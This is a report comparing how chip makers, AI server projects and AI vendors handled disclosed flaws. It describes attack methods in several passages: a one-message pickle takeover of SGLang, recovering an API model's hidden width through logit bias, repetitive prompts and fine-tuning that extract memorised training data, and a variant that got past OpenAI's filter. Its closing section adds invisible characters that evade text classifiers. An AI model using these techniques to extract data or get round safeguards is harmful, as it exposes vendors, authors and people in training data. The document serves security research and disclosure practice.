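A GPU that shows no leak when tested for LeftoverLocals may still expose one user's data to another in other ways. *PAGE404* (2026) cites a later attack, MIGraine, that leaks information between isolated partitions of an NVIDIA GPU. AMD has since had to fix a similar failure to clear a different region of memory, described in its *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*. Imagination Technologies (2026) reported in January that ordinary apps could read values left behind by secure ones.

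### Why a chip maker's fix can take months to reach a phone

LeftoverLocals was a horizontal case among the chip makers and a vertical one for the companies they supply. CERT/CC expected a solution to require chip makers, software library developers, programmers, system integrators and standards bodies to work together.

The owner of an Android phone with a Qualcomm chip gets security fixes through the phone maker, not directly from Qualcomm. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024) describes the process. The chip maker writes new firmware, which runs on the chip, and new drivers, which connect the chip to Android. The phone maker works out which of its models have the flaw, merges the drivers into its own version of Android, packages them with the firmware and tests the result before sending an update to customers. Qualcomm's *January 2024 Security Bulletin*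 (2024) is therefore written for device makers, and in its statement on LeftoverLocals, Qualcomm told users to install updates as their device makers released them.

Klischies and colleagues collected records of 3,676 vulnerabilities in smartphone chipsets, the groups of processors that run a phone. Manufacturers seldom fixed them within the customary 90 days. A single vulnerability often affected hundreds or thousands of phone models, and updates for these models were often heavily delayed, or it was unclear whether they existed.

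Wen, Shen and Wuensche (2024), in *Keep Me Updated*, measured the last part of the delay for GPU drivers. They examined more than 13,000 Android firmware releases from January 2018 to April 2024 and found outdated GPU driver files in about 82 per cent of them. These files stayed out of date for 273 days on average. Qualcomm gives phone makers the source code under a confidentiality agreement, and the phone makers alone decide when to ship a new version. The study suggests that many phones were still exposed long after Qualcomm had a patch, but it does not show how long this particular fix took, because it covers driver updates of every kind and ends three months after LeftoverLocals became public.

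The delay matters more once the details are public. *Aftershock* (2026) describes how fixes to Linux, on which Android is built, appear in public code long before they reach phones, so attackers can study them in the meantime. With LeftoverLocals, attackers did not need to study a fix, because Trail of Bits released working attack code on 16 January.

Desktop and server software has the same problem. Freexian's *CVE-2023-4969*, a tracking page from about December 2024, lists the firmware package in the stable release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, as still vulnerable, though newer branches had the fix. Debian's maintainers had set the issue aside as minor and noted that they might return to it once someone had identified which code changes fixed it. If a chip maker names those changes in its advisory, downstream companies and projects don't have to search for them.

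### Why the outcomes differed

Every major chip maker had the chance to hear about the flaw in the same few months, so a lack of warning doesn't explain why some users waited much longer than others for a fix. A long supply chain explains part of Qualcomm's delay, but not Apple's or AMD's. Apple designs the chip, the operating system and the computer, so it could deliver a fix to M2 MacBook owners without waiting for another company. AMD publishes Windows drivers that anyone can install, and most of the wait for those was the time AMD took to write them. The delays are an imperfect measure of how receptive each vendor was, because the flaw was harder to fix on some chips than on others and NVIDIA probably had a head start.

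A longer embargo would have done little for AMD's customers unless it had lasted into 2025, and it would have kept everyone else from learning about the leak. Publication at least let people who ran sensitive models on affected chips stop sharing those machines, or change their own GPU programs to clear local memory before finishing. Trail of Bits admitted that changing the programs was difficult for many users, because the relevant code is often deep inside libraries that other people wrote.

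It is less clear whether the warning reached the makers of Android phones. CERT/CC's public list of vendors includes Google and the Android project but no other phone maker. But the list also leaves out Qualcomm, which certainly took part, so other phone makers may have received the warning too. If they didn't, their customers depended on Qualcomm to pass it on.

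## ShadowMQ: unsafe code copied between AI servers

CERT/CC could warn all the major makers of graphics chips because there are so few of them, but nobody keeps a list of the developers who have copied a piece of open-source code. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a flaw in inference servers, the programs that load a language model, take in users' prompts and send back the answers. The flaw spread partly through such copying. Lumelsky's employer, the security company Oligo Security, found nearly the same unsafe design in servers from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and the software company Modular, and in two popular open-source projects, vLLM and SGLang.

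### How one message takes over a server

A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on several machines, which have to pass data to one another. These servers passed it using a messaging library, ZeroMQ. The sender turns a Python object, such as a batch of prompts, into bytes, and the receiver turns the bytes back into an object. Some formats, such as JSON, hold only plain data like text, numbers and lists. Pickle, the format used in the attack on Vertex AI's uploads, holds instructions for rebuilding the object. An instruction can name a function to call and the values to give it. Normally that function creates an object, but pickle accepts almost any function, including one that runs operating-system commands.

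The Python version of ZeroMQ, pyzmq, made the mistake easy. Its recv_pyobj function receives a message and immediately loads it as a pickle, so a developer could load network data with pickle without calling pickle directly.

Orca Security, a cloud security company, traced an attack through SGLang in early 2026:

1. An operator starts SGLang with its image-generation features on. SGLang also opens a ZeroMQ port, through which other programs can send it jobs.
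2. The port accepts connections from every network the machine is on and asks for no password.
3. An attacker who can reach the port sends a single message. It is a pickle that names a function for running system commands, together with a command.
4. SGLang hands the message to pickle's loading function. Python follows the instructions and runs the command before SGLang has checked what arrived.
5. The command has all the permissions of the SGLang process. The attacker can copy the model, read users' data, steal credentials and try to reach other machines in the cluster.

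vLLM was harder to attack. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, the US government's record of that flaw, vLLM's secondary machines connected to a primary one and loaded the pickles it sent. An attacker had to take over the primary machine first, or reroute traffic on the local network.

Lumelsky found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some clearly on production AI servers. ZeroMQ has many other uses, so this is not a count of vulnerable servers.

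### Who copied from whom

Oligo first noticed the flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* dates the report to 29 September 2024 and Meta's fix, which replaced pickle with JSON, to 10 October. The maintainer of pyzmq agreed that the code was unsafe but considered this Meta's choice rather than a fault in pyzmq, and added a clear warning to the documentation.

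Oligo then looked for the same pattern in other servers. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its server. The Hacker News (2025) goes further than the evidence in calling Meta's flaw the root cause of the others. Lumelsky gives no example of a project copying from Llama Stack and does not trace NVIDIA's code to a source. Oligo found the flaw at Meta first, but it may have appeared earlier in another project. Some developers may also have made the same mistake independently, by choosing a convenient function whose documentation did not yet include a warning.

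| Project | Identifier | Told | Fixed | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | 29 September 2024 | 10 October 2024 | Fixed in version 0.0.41 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Date unpublished | By 29 April 2025 | Fixed in 0.18.2; two similar flaws, public since May 2026, fixed in 1.2 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Date unpublished | No repair to the old engine | New engine unaffected and on by default since 0.8.0 |
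| Max (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Date unpublished | June 2025, according to Oligo | Versions before 25.6 vulnerable with an experimental option on |
| SGLang | None for Oligo's report; CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 for Orca's | Before November 2025; 4 February 2026 | Only partly after Oligo's report; Orca's two by April 2026 | Further pickle flaws had no patch in July 2026 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | Date unpublished | Not by November 2025 | Vulnerable in November 2025 |

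Lumelsky lists vLLM among the projects that fixed the flaw, but its maintainers wrote in their advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) reproduces, that they "decided not to fix this issue". The flaw affected only the older of vLLM's two engines, and only when it ran one model across several machines. That engine was already off by default and a fix would have required extensive changes, so the maintainers advised anyone still using it to keep it on a secure network, which was a fairly sensible mitigation.

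NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) told users to update, and Lumelsky reports that the new version checks a signature on each message before loading it. But a year later NVIDIA disclosed two more cases of unsafe loading in other parts of the same program. MITRE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) is the official record of one of them.

Modular's users waited five months after the fix for a published identifier. MITRE's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025) was published on 18 November 2025, five days after Lumelsky's article. According to OSV's *GHSA-7xcv-9j6c-2fmc* (2025), the flaw affected only users who had turned on the experimental option, which limited the risk in the meantime.

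### Why Meta's identifier did not warn the others

Meta's CVE identifier became public in October 2024, six months before NVIDIA released its fix. GCVE (2024) lists a single affected product, Llama Stack. The description mentions the mistake, using pickle for messages between programs, so an NVIDIA engineer who read it might have thought of NVIDIA's own code. But few engineers read such records for ideas. Tens of thousands of them appear each year, and security teams sort them by product name. *CVE-2024-50050*, the tracking page of the Linux project Debian, has the note "NOT-FOR-US: Llama Stack", which Debian's maintainers use for software they do not distribute. Nothing in the record gave them a reason to search other packages for the same code.

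Companies rely on dependency scanners for much of this sorting. A scanner lists the packages a program installs, with their version numbers, and looks each one up in a database of known vulnerabilities. This works when one project uses another as a package. But SGLang's developers copied a file from vLLM into their own code, so a scanner would not connect that file with an advisory about vLLM.

A scanner would list pyzmq, but pyzmq had no identifier for this flaw because its function worked as its developers intended. An identifier would have alerted every project that used the library, including those that used it safely. The official records put these flaws in the same category, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", but that category covers too many unrelated bugs to serve as a warning.

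Scanners can also miss the flaw in a product that has a CVE identifier for it. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) gives 0.8.5.post1 as the last affected version of vLLM, but OSV's other record for the same flaw lists every version before 0.10.0. Whether someone running the old engine in version 0.9 gets a warning may depend on which record their scanner reads.

### What would have caught it

Searching public code for the pattern was the most reliable method, and it is how Oligo found the other projects. A text search for recv_pyobj, or for pickle's loading function, lists the places to check. Someone then has to work out whether network data can reach each one. Orca counted more than 20 such calls in SGLang alone.

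Meta could have run this search in October 2024 and written to the other projects. Oligo did contact them, but apparently one at a time. Oligo wrote in its article on Meta's flaw that several AI frameworks used pyzmq unsafely and that it would describe more cases later. Any attacker who read this could have searched for those cases too. Oligo might have done better to finish its search first and arrange a common publication date, as Trail of Bits did with the chip makers. Meta's users would then have waited longer for an explanation of their update, though.

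Warning the projects known to have copied the code would have helped SGLang and Modular. vLLM's maintainers cannot know everyone who has copied their code, but they can search for "Adapted from vLLM". vLLM's *Security Policy* offers early notice of serious flaws, typically a few days before a release, to approved organisations that ship or use vLLM. A competing project that has copied one file may not qualify. Laws that require companies to report flaws in a component to its maintainer have a similar gap, because they depend on someone recognising the copied file as a component.

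Even with early notice, SGLang would have had no fix to copy, because vLLM's maintainers had moved to a new engine and left the old code unchanged. They chose not to fix it because most vLLM users no longer ran it, but that reason did not apply to SGLang.

Better records of borrowed code would have made the warning automatic. The comment in SGLang's file identifies where the code came from, but a scanner that checks package names does not detect it. If developers recorded the original project, file and version in a standard form, a tool could alert them whenever that project published an advisory. Such a tool could have connected SGLang and Modular to vLLM in May 2025. It would not have connected any of them to Llama Stack unless they had copied from it, so developers would still need to search for the unsafe pattern.

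Companies that maintain their own modified versions of TensorRT-LLM have the same problem. Corgea, a security company, advises them to search their code for unsafe loading calls. It also recommends checking container images, the bundles in which companies deploy software, because an image can include TensorRT-LLM even when the application's package list does not.

### SGLang's unanswered reports

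Lumelsky wrote in November 2025 that SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis but made only incomplete fixes. On 4 February 2026, Igor Stepansky, a researcher at Orca, reported two more network flaws of the same kind to the project and to CERT/CC. CERT/CC wrote to the maintainers directly, sought help from the US government's cybersecurity agency and eventually wrote a patch itself, but the maintainers did not reply. The parties had planned to publish on 26 March, but Orca's article and CERT/CC's notice came out about two weeks earlier.

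Another security team, Antiproof, independently found one of the two flaws and told the maintainers on 10 March, the day before Orca published. Such coincidences are probably more common once a pattern is published, because people then know what to look for. This makes it riskier to wait for a maintainer who does not answer.

A week after publication, a contributor publicly proposed a fix on SGLang's GitHub page. The maintainers were friendly and fairly quick in the discussion, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026). One asked how much the change would slow SGLang down. The contributor measured a delay of 300 to 500 billionths of a second per message, which the maintainer accepted as negligible.

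The proposed fix was a filter that stopped pickle from calling any function on a list of those known to be dangerous. Another maintainer objected that attackers could always find a way around the list and gave an example. The two agreed to use the filter only for a minor flaw in a debugging script, and to replace pickle in the network code later. SGLang accepted the smaller change on 27 March, eight days after the contributor proposed it. A CERT/CC coordinator later asked on the same page for a contact for future cases.

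SGLang's developers were therefore receptive to a public proposal that included code, but not to private reports. Some of the private reports may have gone to people who weren't checking for them. But a project that can be reached only in public can't protect its users with an embargo, because attackers can read the reports too.

CERT/CC lists version 0.5.10 as addressing both of Orca's network flaws and the script. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) included another ZeroMQ port that loaded pickles. In July, its *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) added another. CERT/CC got no response in either case. On 30 July, CERT/CC described an attack that got past the filter in another part of SGLang, much as the maintainer had predicted in March. The developers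 had started moving the code to msgpack, a format for plain data, but pickle was still the default.

### Limited time and private networks

Volunteers do much of the work on open-source software, and they owe its users no particular standard of support. Replacing pickle is also harder than it looks. Msgpack cannot directly hold tensors, the arrays of numbers that models work with, so developers have to convert them. Signing every message, as NVIDIA does, keeps the old format but requires a secret key on each machine. In *fix*, lucrbvi (2026) offered to replace pickle with JSON in LightLLM, a similar server. A reviewer warned that JSON could not handle some of the program's objects and that the change would probably make the program fail. The proposal was still open two months later, in May 2026.

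The companies that depend on this software could do more of the work. Lumelsky lists xAI, LinkedIn, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among SGLang's adopters, based on the project's own page. Any of them could assign an engineer to review about twenty unsafe calls.

Maintainers also argue that these ports belong on private networks, where strangers cannot reach them. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that all traffic between machines is insecure by default and must stay on an isolated network. One SGLang maintainer made the same point in the March discussion and thought the official descriptions exaggerated the danger. The makers of Ray, a system for spreading AI work across many machines, have defended a similar design. The severity scores reflect this disagreement. Meta rated its flaw 6.3 out of 10, while Snyk, a security company, rated it 9.3. According to NVIDIA's description of the TensorRT-LLM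 flaw, an attacker needs local access to the server (GCVE, 2025).

The argument is reasonable for a cluster that runs only trusted jobs behind a firewall, and vLLM at least tells operators plainly what they have to do. The argument is much weaker for SGLang. Orca found that SGLang ignored its own setting for the vulnerable port's address and listened on every network. Antiproof found that every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide used an option that also opened the second port to other machines. An operator could follow the guide exactly and still depend on a firewall that its examples did not set up. SGLang's ordinary text-only configuration did not open the ports that Orca reported, which limited the number of people at risk.

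Sarathi-Serve is a different case because it is a research framework. Researchers often stop working on such programs once they have published the results, so there may be nobody left to repair them. Microsoft could still have posted a notice telling people not to expose the program to a network or reuse its messaging code. In November 2025 the flaw also had no CVE identifier, so a developer who copied the code then would have found no warning in the vulnerability databases.

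## Model stealing through an API: a flaw shared by OpenAI and Google

In December 2023, researchers told OpenAI and Google that customers could work out part of a secret model by sending it ordinary requests. Both companies changed their APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' programs use a model, before the researchers published in March 2024. Both responded much better than SGLang's maintainers, who did not reply when CERT/CC reported flaws in their server.

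*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovers the last layer of a language model and, with it, the model's hidden width, a measure of size that OpenAI and Google had kept secret.

### How scores reveal a model's width

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its last layer multiplies the hidden vector, a short list of numbers of the kind that leaked in LeftoverLocals, by a large table of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. This is written z = Wh, where h is the hidden vector, W is the table of weights and z is the list of scores. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, but the length of a hidden vector, called the hidden width, is usually only a few thousand.

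Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of two:

| Token | Weights | Prompt 1, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| sun | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| sea | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The score for "sea" on the first prompt is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. An attacker sees the scores but not the weights or the hidden vectors, yet can still notice that the third column of scores is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt will also give a mixture of the first two columns, because every hidden vector has only two numbers. This means the table of scores has rank two. The rank can never be higher than the hidden width, and with enough varied prompts the two are almost always equal. The attacker therefore collects columns until new ones are only mixtures of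 earlier ones, and counts the columns that were not.

Real scores contain small rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore calculates singular values, which measure how far the columns spread out in each independent direction. For the toy table they are 14.2, 3.5 and 0. If the API returned 10.01 instead of 10 for the last score, the third value would be about 0.002, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the second. The attacker looks for the biggest such drop.

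Carlini and colleagues checked the method on six open models whose widths were already public. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768, and the team found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

The same calculation recovers the weights, up to a choice of coordinates. Doubling every weight and halving every number in the hidden vectors would leave the scores unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell from the scores which version the vendor uses. The attack is also limited to the last layer, because the earlier layers do more than multiply and add.

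### Reading the scores through the API

OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not the full list of scores. Log probabilities are the scores shifted by a common amount so that the probabilities add up to one. The API also had a setting called logit bias, which let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens by up to 100. Developers use it to steer a model towards some words and away from others.

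An attacker could combine the two features to read any score. In the toy model, "sea" has the highest score on the first prompt. Suppose the API returns only the top two tokens and the attacker wants the score for "dog". Adding a bias of 10 lifts "dog" from 1 to 11, and the API returns about −0.004 for "dog" and −6.004 for "sea". "Dog" is now 6 ahead, so subtracting the added 10 shows that its true score is 4 below that of "sea".

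If each reply gives scores for five tokens, the attacker can use the top token as a reference and learn the scores of the other four. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes about 25,000 queries for each prompt. Finding only the model's width takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the width.

### What the team recovered

OpenAI gave the team permission in advance to attack five of its models. The team had no such permission for any other company's production models, so it published no results for Google's.

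| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. For ada and babbage, the team's copy of the last layer was nearly identical to the original after they aligned the coordinates.

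The direct harm was small. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers below it, though the width gives competitors a clue to a model's total size. They were more worried that they had been able to recover any weights at all from a commercial model, which most researchers, themselves included, had thought impractical.

### Both companies change their APIs

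The researchers give their timeline in a web post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised the method would work on commercial APIs. They built a demonstration in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular ones that were not, in case a variant worked on them. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out on 11 March.

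At OpenAI's request, the team did not publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. It published the other three models' widths because OpenAI had since retired those models. To protect the newer models' weights, the team never ran the full attack on those models, and it deleted all the data it had collected.

This disclosure went about as well as a coordinated disclosure can, but conditions were unusually favourable. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so the finders had colleagues at both companies. An outsider would probably have found it harder to get permission for the tests or to have the results confirmed. The flaw also exposed the vendors' own secrets rather than their customers' data, so the vendors had a strong reason to act whether or not their disclosure policies covered model extraction.

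Carlini and colleagues proposed several defences, most of which would have taken something away from users:

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops it | Developers can no longer steer the output this way |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Stops it | Developers can block words but not promote them |
| Forbid using logit bias and log probabilities together | Makes it about ten times dearer | Developers lose probabilities that reflect their bias |
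| Add random noise to the scores | Stops it if there is enough noise | The scores become less useful |
| Limit biased queries for each prompt | Slows it | The vendor has to track queries across all its users |
| Add false dimensions to the last layer | Gives the attacker too large a width | Slight disturbance to the model's predictions |
| Redesign the last layer | Stops it | More computation |

Both companies restricted the use of logit bias together with log probabilities. In OpenAI's version, a bias still changes what the model writes but not the log probabilities the API returns, so an attacker can no longer use it to push an unlikely token into the returned list.

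Some developers had relied on the old behaviour for harmless purposes and had to work out for themselves what had happened. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer had been giving a few tokens a bias of 100 so that the log probabilities would cover only those tokens, and first suspected an outdated software version. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a different developer wanted to remove certain tokens and sample from the rest. A reply noted that the API now returned the top 20 log probabilities instead of the top 5. This helps only developers whose tokens are among the 20 most likely.

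The change did not fully fix the flaw. An attacker can work without log probabilities by raising a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed reveals the score. The best version of this method takes 3.7 queries per score, versus a quarter of a query for the original attack. Even at ten times the price, measuring gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost about $2,000, which a serious competitor could afford. Anthropic was never exposed to the attack because it did not offer logit bias.

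In mid-2026 OpenAI still offered a bias of −100 to 100 on some of its models. The slower attack should in principle work on those, unless OpenAI has added protections that outsiders cannot see.

The scores that remain visible can also leak information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, details that the question had not asked about. Restricting logit bias does not prevent this leak, which exposes the input rather than the model's weights. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported another shared leak, which let them recover reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all encrypted to keep it from users.

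### A second team publishes an estimate

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, found the same flaw independently and reported it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024. The singular values of these scores dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which put the measured width in that range. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty responses can only make the measured width too large. They added that most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters.

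Their paper appeared the same month as Carlini's. OpenAI had asked for the width of gpt-3.5-turbo to stay secret, but within weeks an estimate for a slightly later version of the model was public. OpenAI has confirmed the exact figures only to Carlini's team, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the estimate is.

The embargo protected OpenAI partly by luck. Finlayson and colleagues were running their queries while OpenAI was still preparing its change, and if they had published in February, attackers could have used the cheap version of the method straight away. Another group had already published part of the method in November 2023, showing how to read hidden scores with logit bias. Carlini and colleagues argue that malicious actors were likely to find such a simple attack too, which also matters when deciding how long an embargo should last.

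The two teams disagreed about whether the API needed changing. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call the leak a feature. The set of score lists a model can produce works as a signature, which customers could use to check which model they were getting. If the scores changed but the signature did not, the vendor had probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. An auditor could also use the signature to catch a company selling access to someone else's open-weight model in breach of its licence. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm to vendors.

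Knowing a model's width does not let a competitor copy it, so the harm was limited. But the vendors had decided for commercial reasons to keep their designs secret, and private disclosure let them choose between secrecy and openness before everyone knew how to run the attack. Their choice made the theft more expensive, but it also made it more expensive for customers to run checks of this kind.

Finlayson and colleagues also doubted that OpenAI's defence would last. Reading a model's scores without log probabilities is slow at first, but it takes far fewer queries once somebody has mapped the model's possible outputs. That person could publish the map for others to use.

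### Memorised text in ChatGPT

Several of the same researchers had reported a different leak to OpenAI four months earlier. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT had memorised parts of its training data. Its chatbot training normally kept this text out of its answers, but a certain kind of repetitive prompt made the model abandon the task and produce unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from the training data. The team extracted more than 10,000 memorised examples with $200 of queries. Some of the output contained people's email addresses and phone numbers.

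According to the team's web post, *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, a team member noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. On 31 July the team realised that the output included training data. It sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. It also told the makers of the open models it had studied. Other people had noticed the behaviour by early August but did not realise where the text came from.

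OpenAI began to reject prompts containing the simplest form of the repetition. The filter blocked the published prompt when a reporter tried it, as described in 404 Media's *Google researchers attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data*.

But the filter did not necessarily protect people who used the model through another company. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a test in which a version of gpt-3.5-turbo on Microsoft's Azure cloud still broke off and produced random text, while the same version on OpenAI's own API did not. The journalist who ran the test could not confirm that the text was training data. Still, the result suggests that a vendor that blocks an exploit in its own service also has to tell the other companies that host the model.

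The filter also left a gap in OpenAI's own service. Engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox found that a slightly more complex repetition got past it. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes extracting memorised text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT-4 text was a Bible passage, not private data, but OpenAI confirmed that both cases were training-data extraction. Dropbox reported the gap on 24 January 2024, and by 29 January OpenAI was blocking the new form as well. OpenAI had asked Dropbox to wait 90 days before publishing but let it publish after 55.

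OpenAI was receptive in both cases, and the second time it acted within five days. However, each time it blocked an exploit, a particular way of attacking a system, without fixing the underlying vulnerability. The team's web post compares this with a website that is open to SQL injection. A firewall can reject requests that contain a known malicious phrase, but until someone fixes the site's code, attackers can word the command differently. The underlying weaknesses in ChatGPT were that the model had memorised text and that unusual prompts could make it stop behaving like a chatbot.

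OpenAI's response to model stealing was also only a mitigation, but a much broader one. Every cheap version of that attack needed log probabilities that responded to a bias, and OpenAI could withdraw those for all prompts at once. Memorised text, by contrast, can appear in any answer, and no filter can cover every prompt that might produce it.

### Later work on the causes

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explained why the repetitive prompts worked, at least in open models. A model's first layer marks the first token of a text, and a particular neuron in a later layer amplifies that mark, so the rest of the model attends strongly to the token. This helps the model write fluently. But the first layer averages over the tokens so far, and the average of a thousand copies of one word is almost the same as a single copy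 at the start. The model therefore treats the repeated words as first tokens too, which disrupts its output.

Yona and colleagues used this explanation to design a new attack that needs no exact repetition and would get past a filter that looks for it. They also made a small correction to the model that stopped both attacks without making it worse at other tasks. This comes much closer to a fix than a filter does, but it addresses only one of the two weaknesses, because the corrected model still contains whatever text it has memorised.

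*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the ChatGPT study, describes another way to get that text out. The team used OpenAI's own tuning service to undo much of GPT-3.5's chatbot training for about $3. In the strongest version of the attack, nearly 17 per cent of the model's output consisted of long passages that matched text already on the internet, compared with under 0.1 per cent before. The team considered this harder to block than the repetitive prompts, because OpenAI would have to change the tuning service significantly.

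In 2023 the team believed that its repetitive prompt worked on no production model except ChatGPT. The expanded study showed that the flaw also affected Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out after the first paper, though the team extracted training text from only 23 documents. A finder's list of affected vendors can go out of date as soon as a company releases a new model.

By 2025 researchers were reporting memorisation to four vendors at once. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four production models the opening words of well-known books and asked them to continue. The share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that came back nearly word for word varied widely:

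| Model | Vendor | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% | Yes |

These figures come from single runs with different settings, so they are not a ranking of the vendors. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of its experiments recovered 10 per cent or less.

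Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and said they would wait 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. When the period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Vendors have less reason to hurry with memorisation than they had with model stealing, because memorised text mainly harms authors and people whose personal details are in the training data. Admitting the problem may also help a vendor's opponents in copyright cases, which depend partly on how easily a model reproduces protected work. Even a willing vendor can do little in 90 days about text stored throughout a model's weights, except withdraw the model. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by 29 November, but Ahmed and colleagues do not say whether their report influenced the removal.

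## Invisible characters: the same researchers report to software makers and AI vendors

In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge reported closely related flaws to both makers of ordinary software and AI vendors, so their case lets us compare how the two groups responded. Carlini's and Ahmed's teams reported only to AI vendors. Boucher and Anderson told nineteen makers of programming tools about a flaw called Trojan Source, and nine promised a fix. They told four suppliers of language systems, such as translation services, about a flaw called Bad Characters. More than two years later, Boucher knew of a change at only one of the four.

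In *Talking Trojan* (2022), their study of the responses, Boucher and Anderson call the Trojan Source disclosure a natural experiment. Many organisations received the same news at about the same time, so the researchers could compare how each one responded.

### Text that people and programs read differently

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all websites, gives every character its own number, such as 65 for capital A. Some characters are invisible. Several of these control the direction of the text, so that a Hebrew phrase can sit inside an English sentence. People read what the screen shows, while programs read the stored numbers, so an attacker can use invisible characters to show people something different from what a program processes.

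One method puts an invisible character in the middle of a word, so a program no longer recognises it. Another uses look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin x. A third uses the direction controls to display characters in a different order from the order in which they are stored.

The attack in Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* relies mainly on reordering. The paper demonstrates it with a short Python program that withdraws money from a bank account. A comment (a note for human readers that Python ignores) appears to end with the word "return". In the stored text, the comment ends just before that word, so Python treats "return" as a command and leaves the function early. Anyone reading the code would expect Alice's balance to fall from 100 to 50, but it stays at 100.

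The same trick worked in C, Java, Rust and most of the other languages the researchers tried. This matters because open-source projects accept code from strangers, and their main protection is having someone read it first.

Bad Characters applies these methods to language models. An attacker can get an insult past a filter for abusive messages by replacing a few letters with look-alikes, and people can still read it normally. Hidden characters can also cause mistranslations. In one test, the team tried to force a chosen answer from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With up to five hidden changes per sentence, the team succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time, compared with about a third by chance.

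### Fast replies and quick rejections

*Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) gives the fullest account of the Trojan Source disclosure. The researchers had the idea on 26 June 2021. Between 25 July and 4 August, they sent a two-page summary with suggested mitigations to 13 companies and open-source projects. They wrote to others as they found more affected products, and published on 1 November, 99 days after the first report.

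All 19 recipients confirmed receiving the report. Five of the first 13 used an outside company, HackerOne or Bugcrowd, to receive and sort reports. These platforms often replied within a few hours, but many of the replies closed the report as harmless. Their staff work from a list of the problems each client wants to hear about and are good at recognising familiar bugs, but Trojan Source was new and didn't match anything on the lists.

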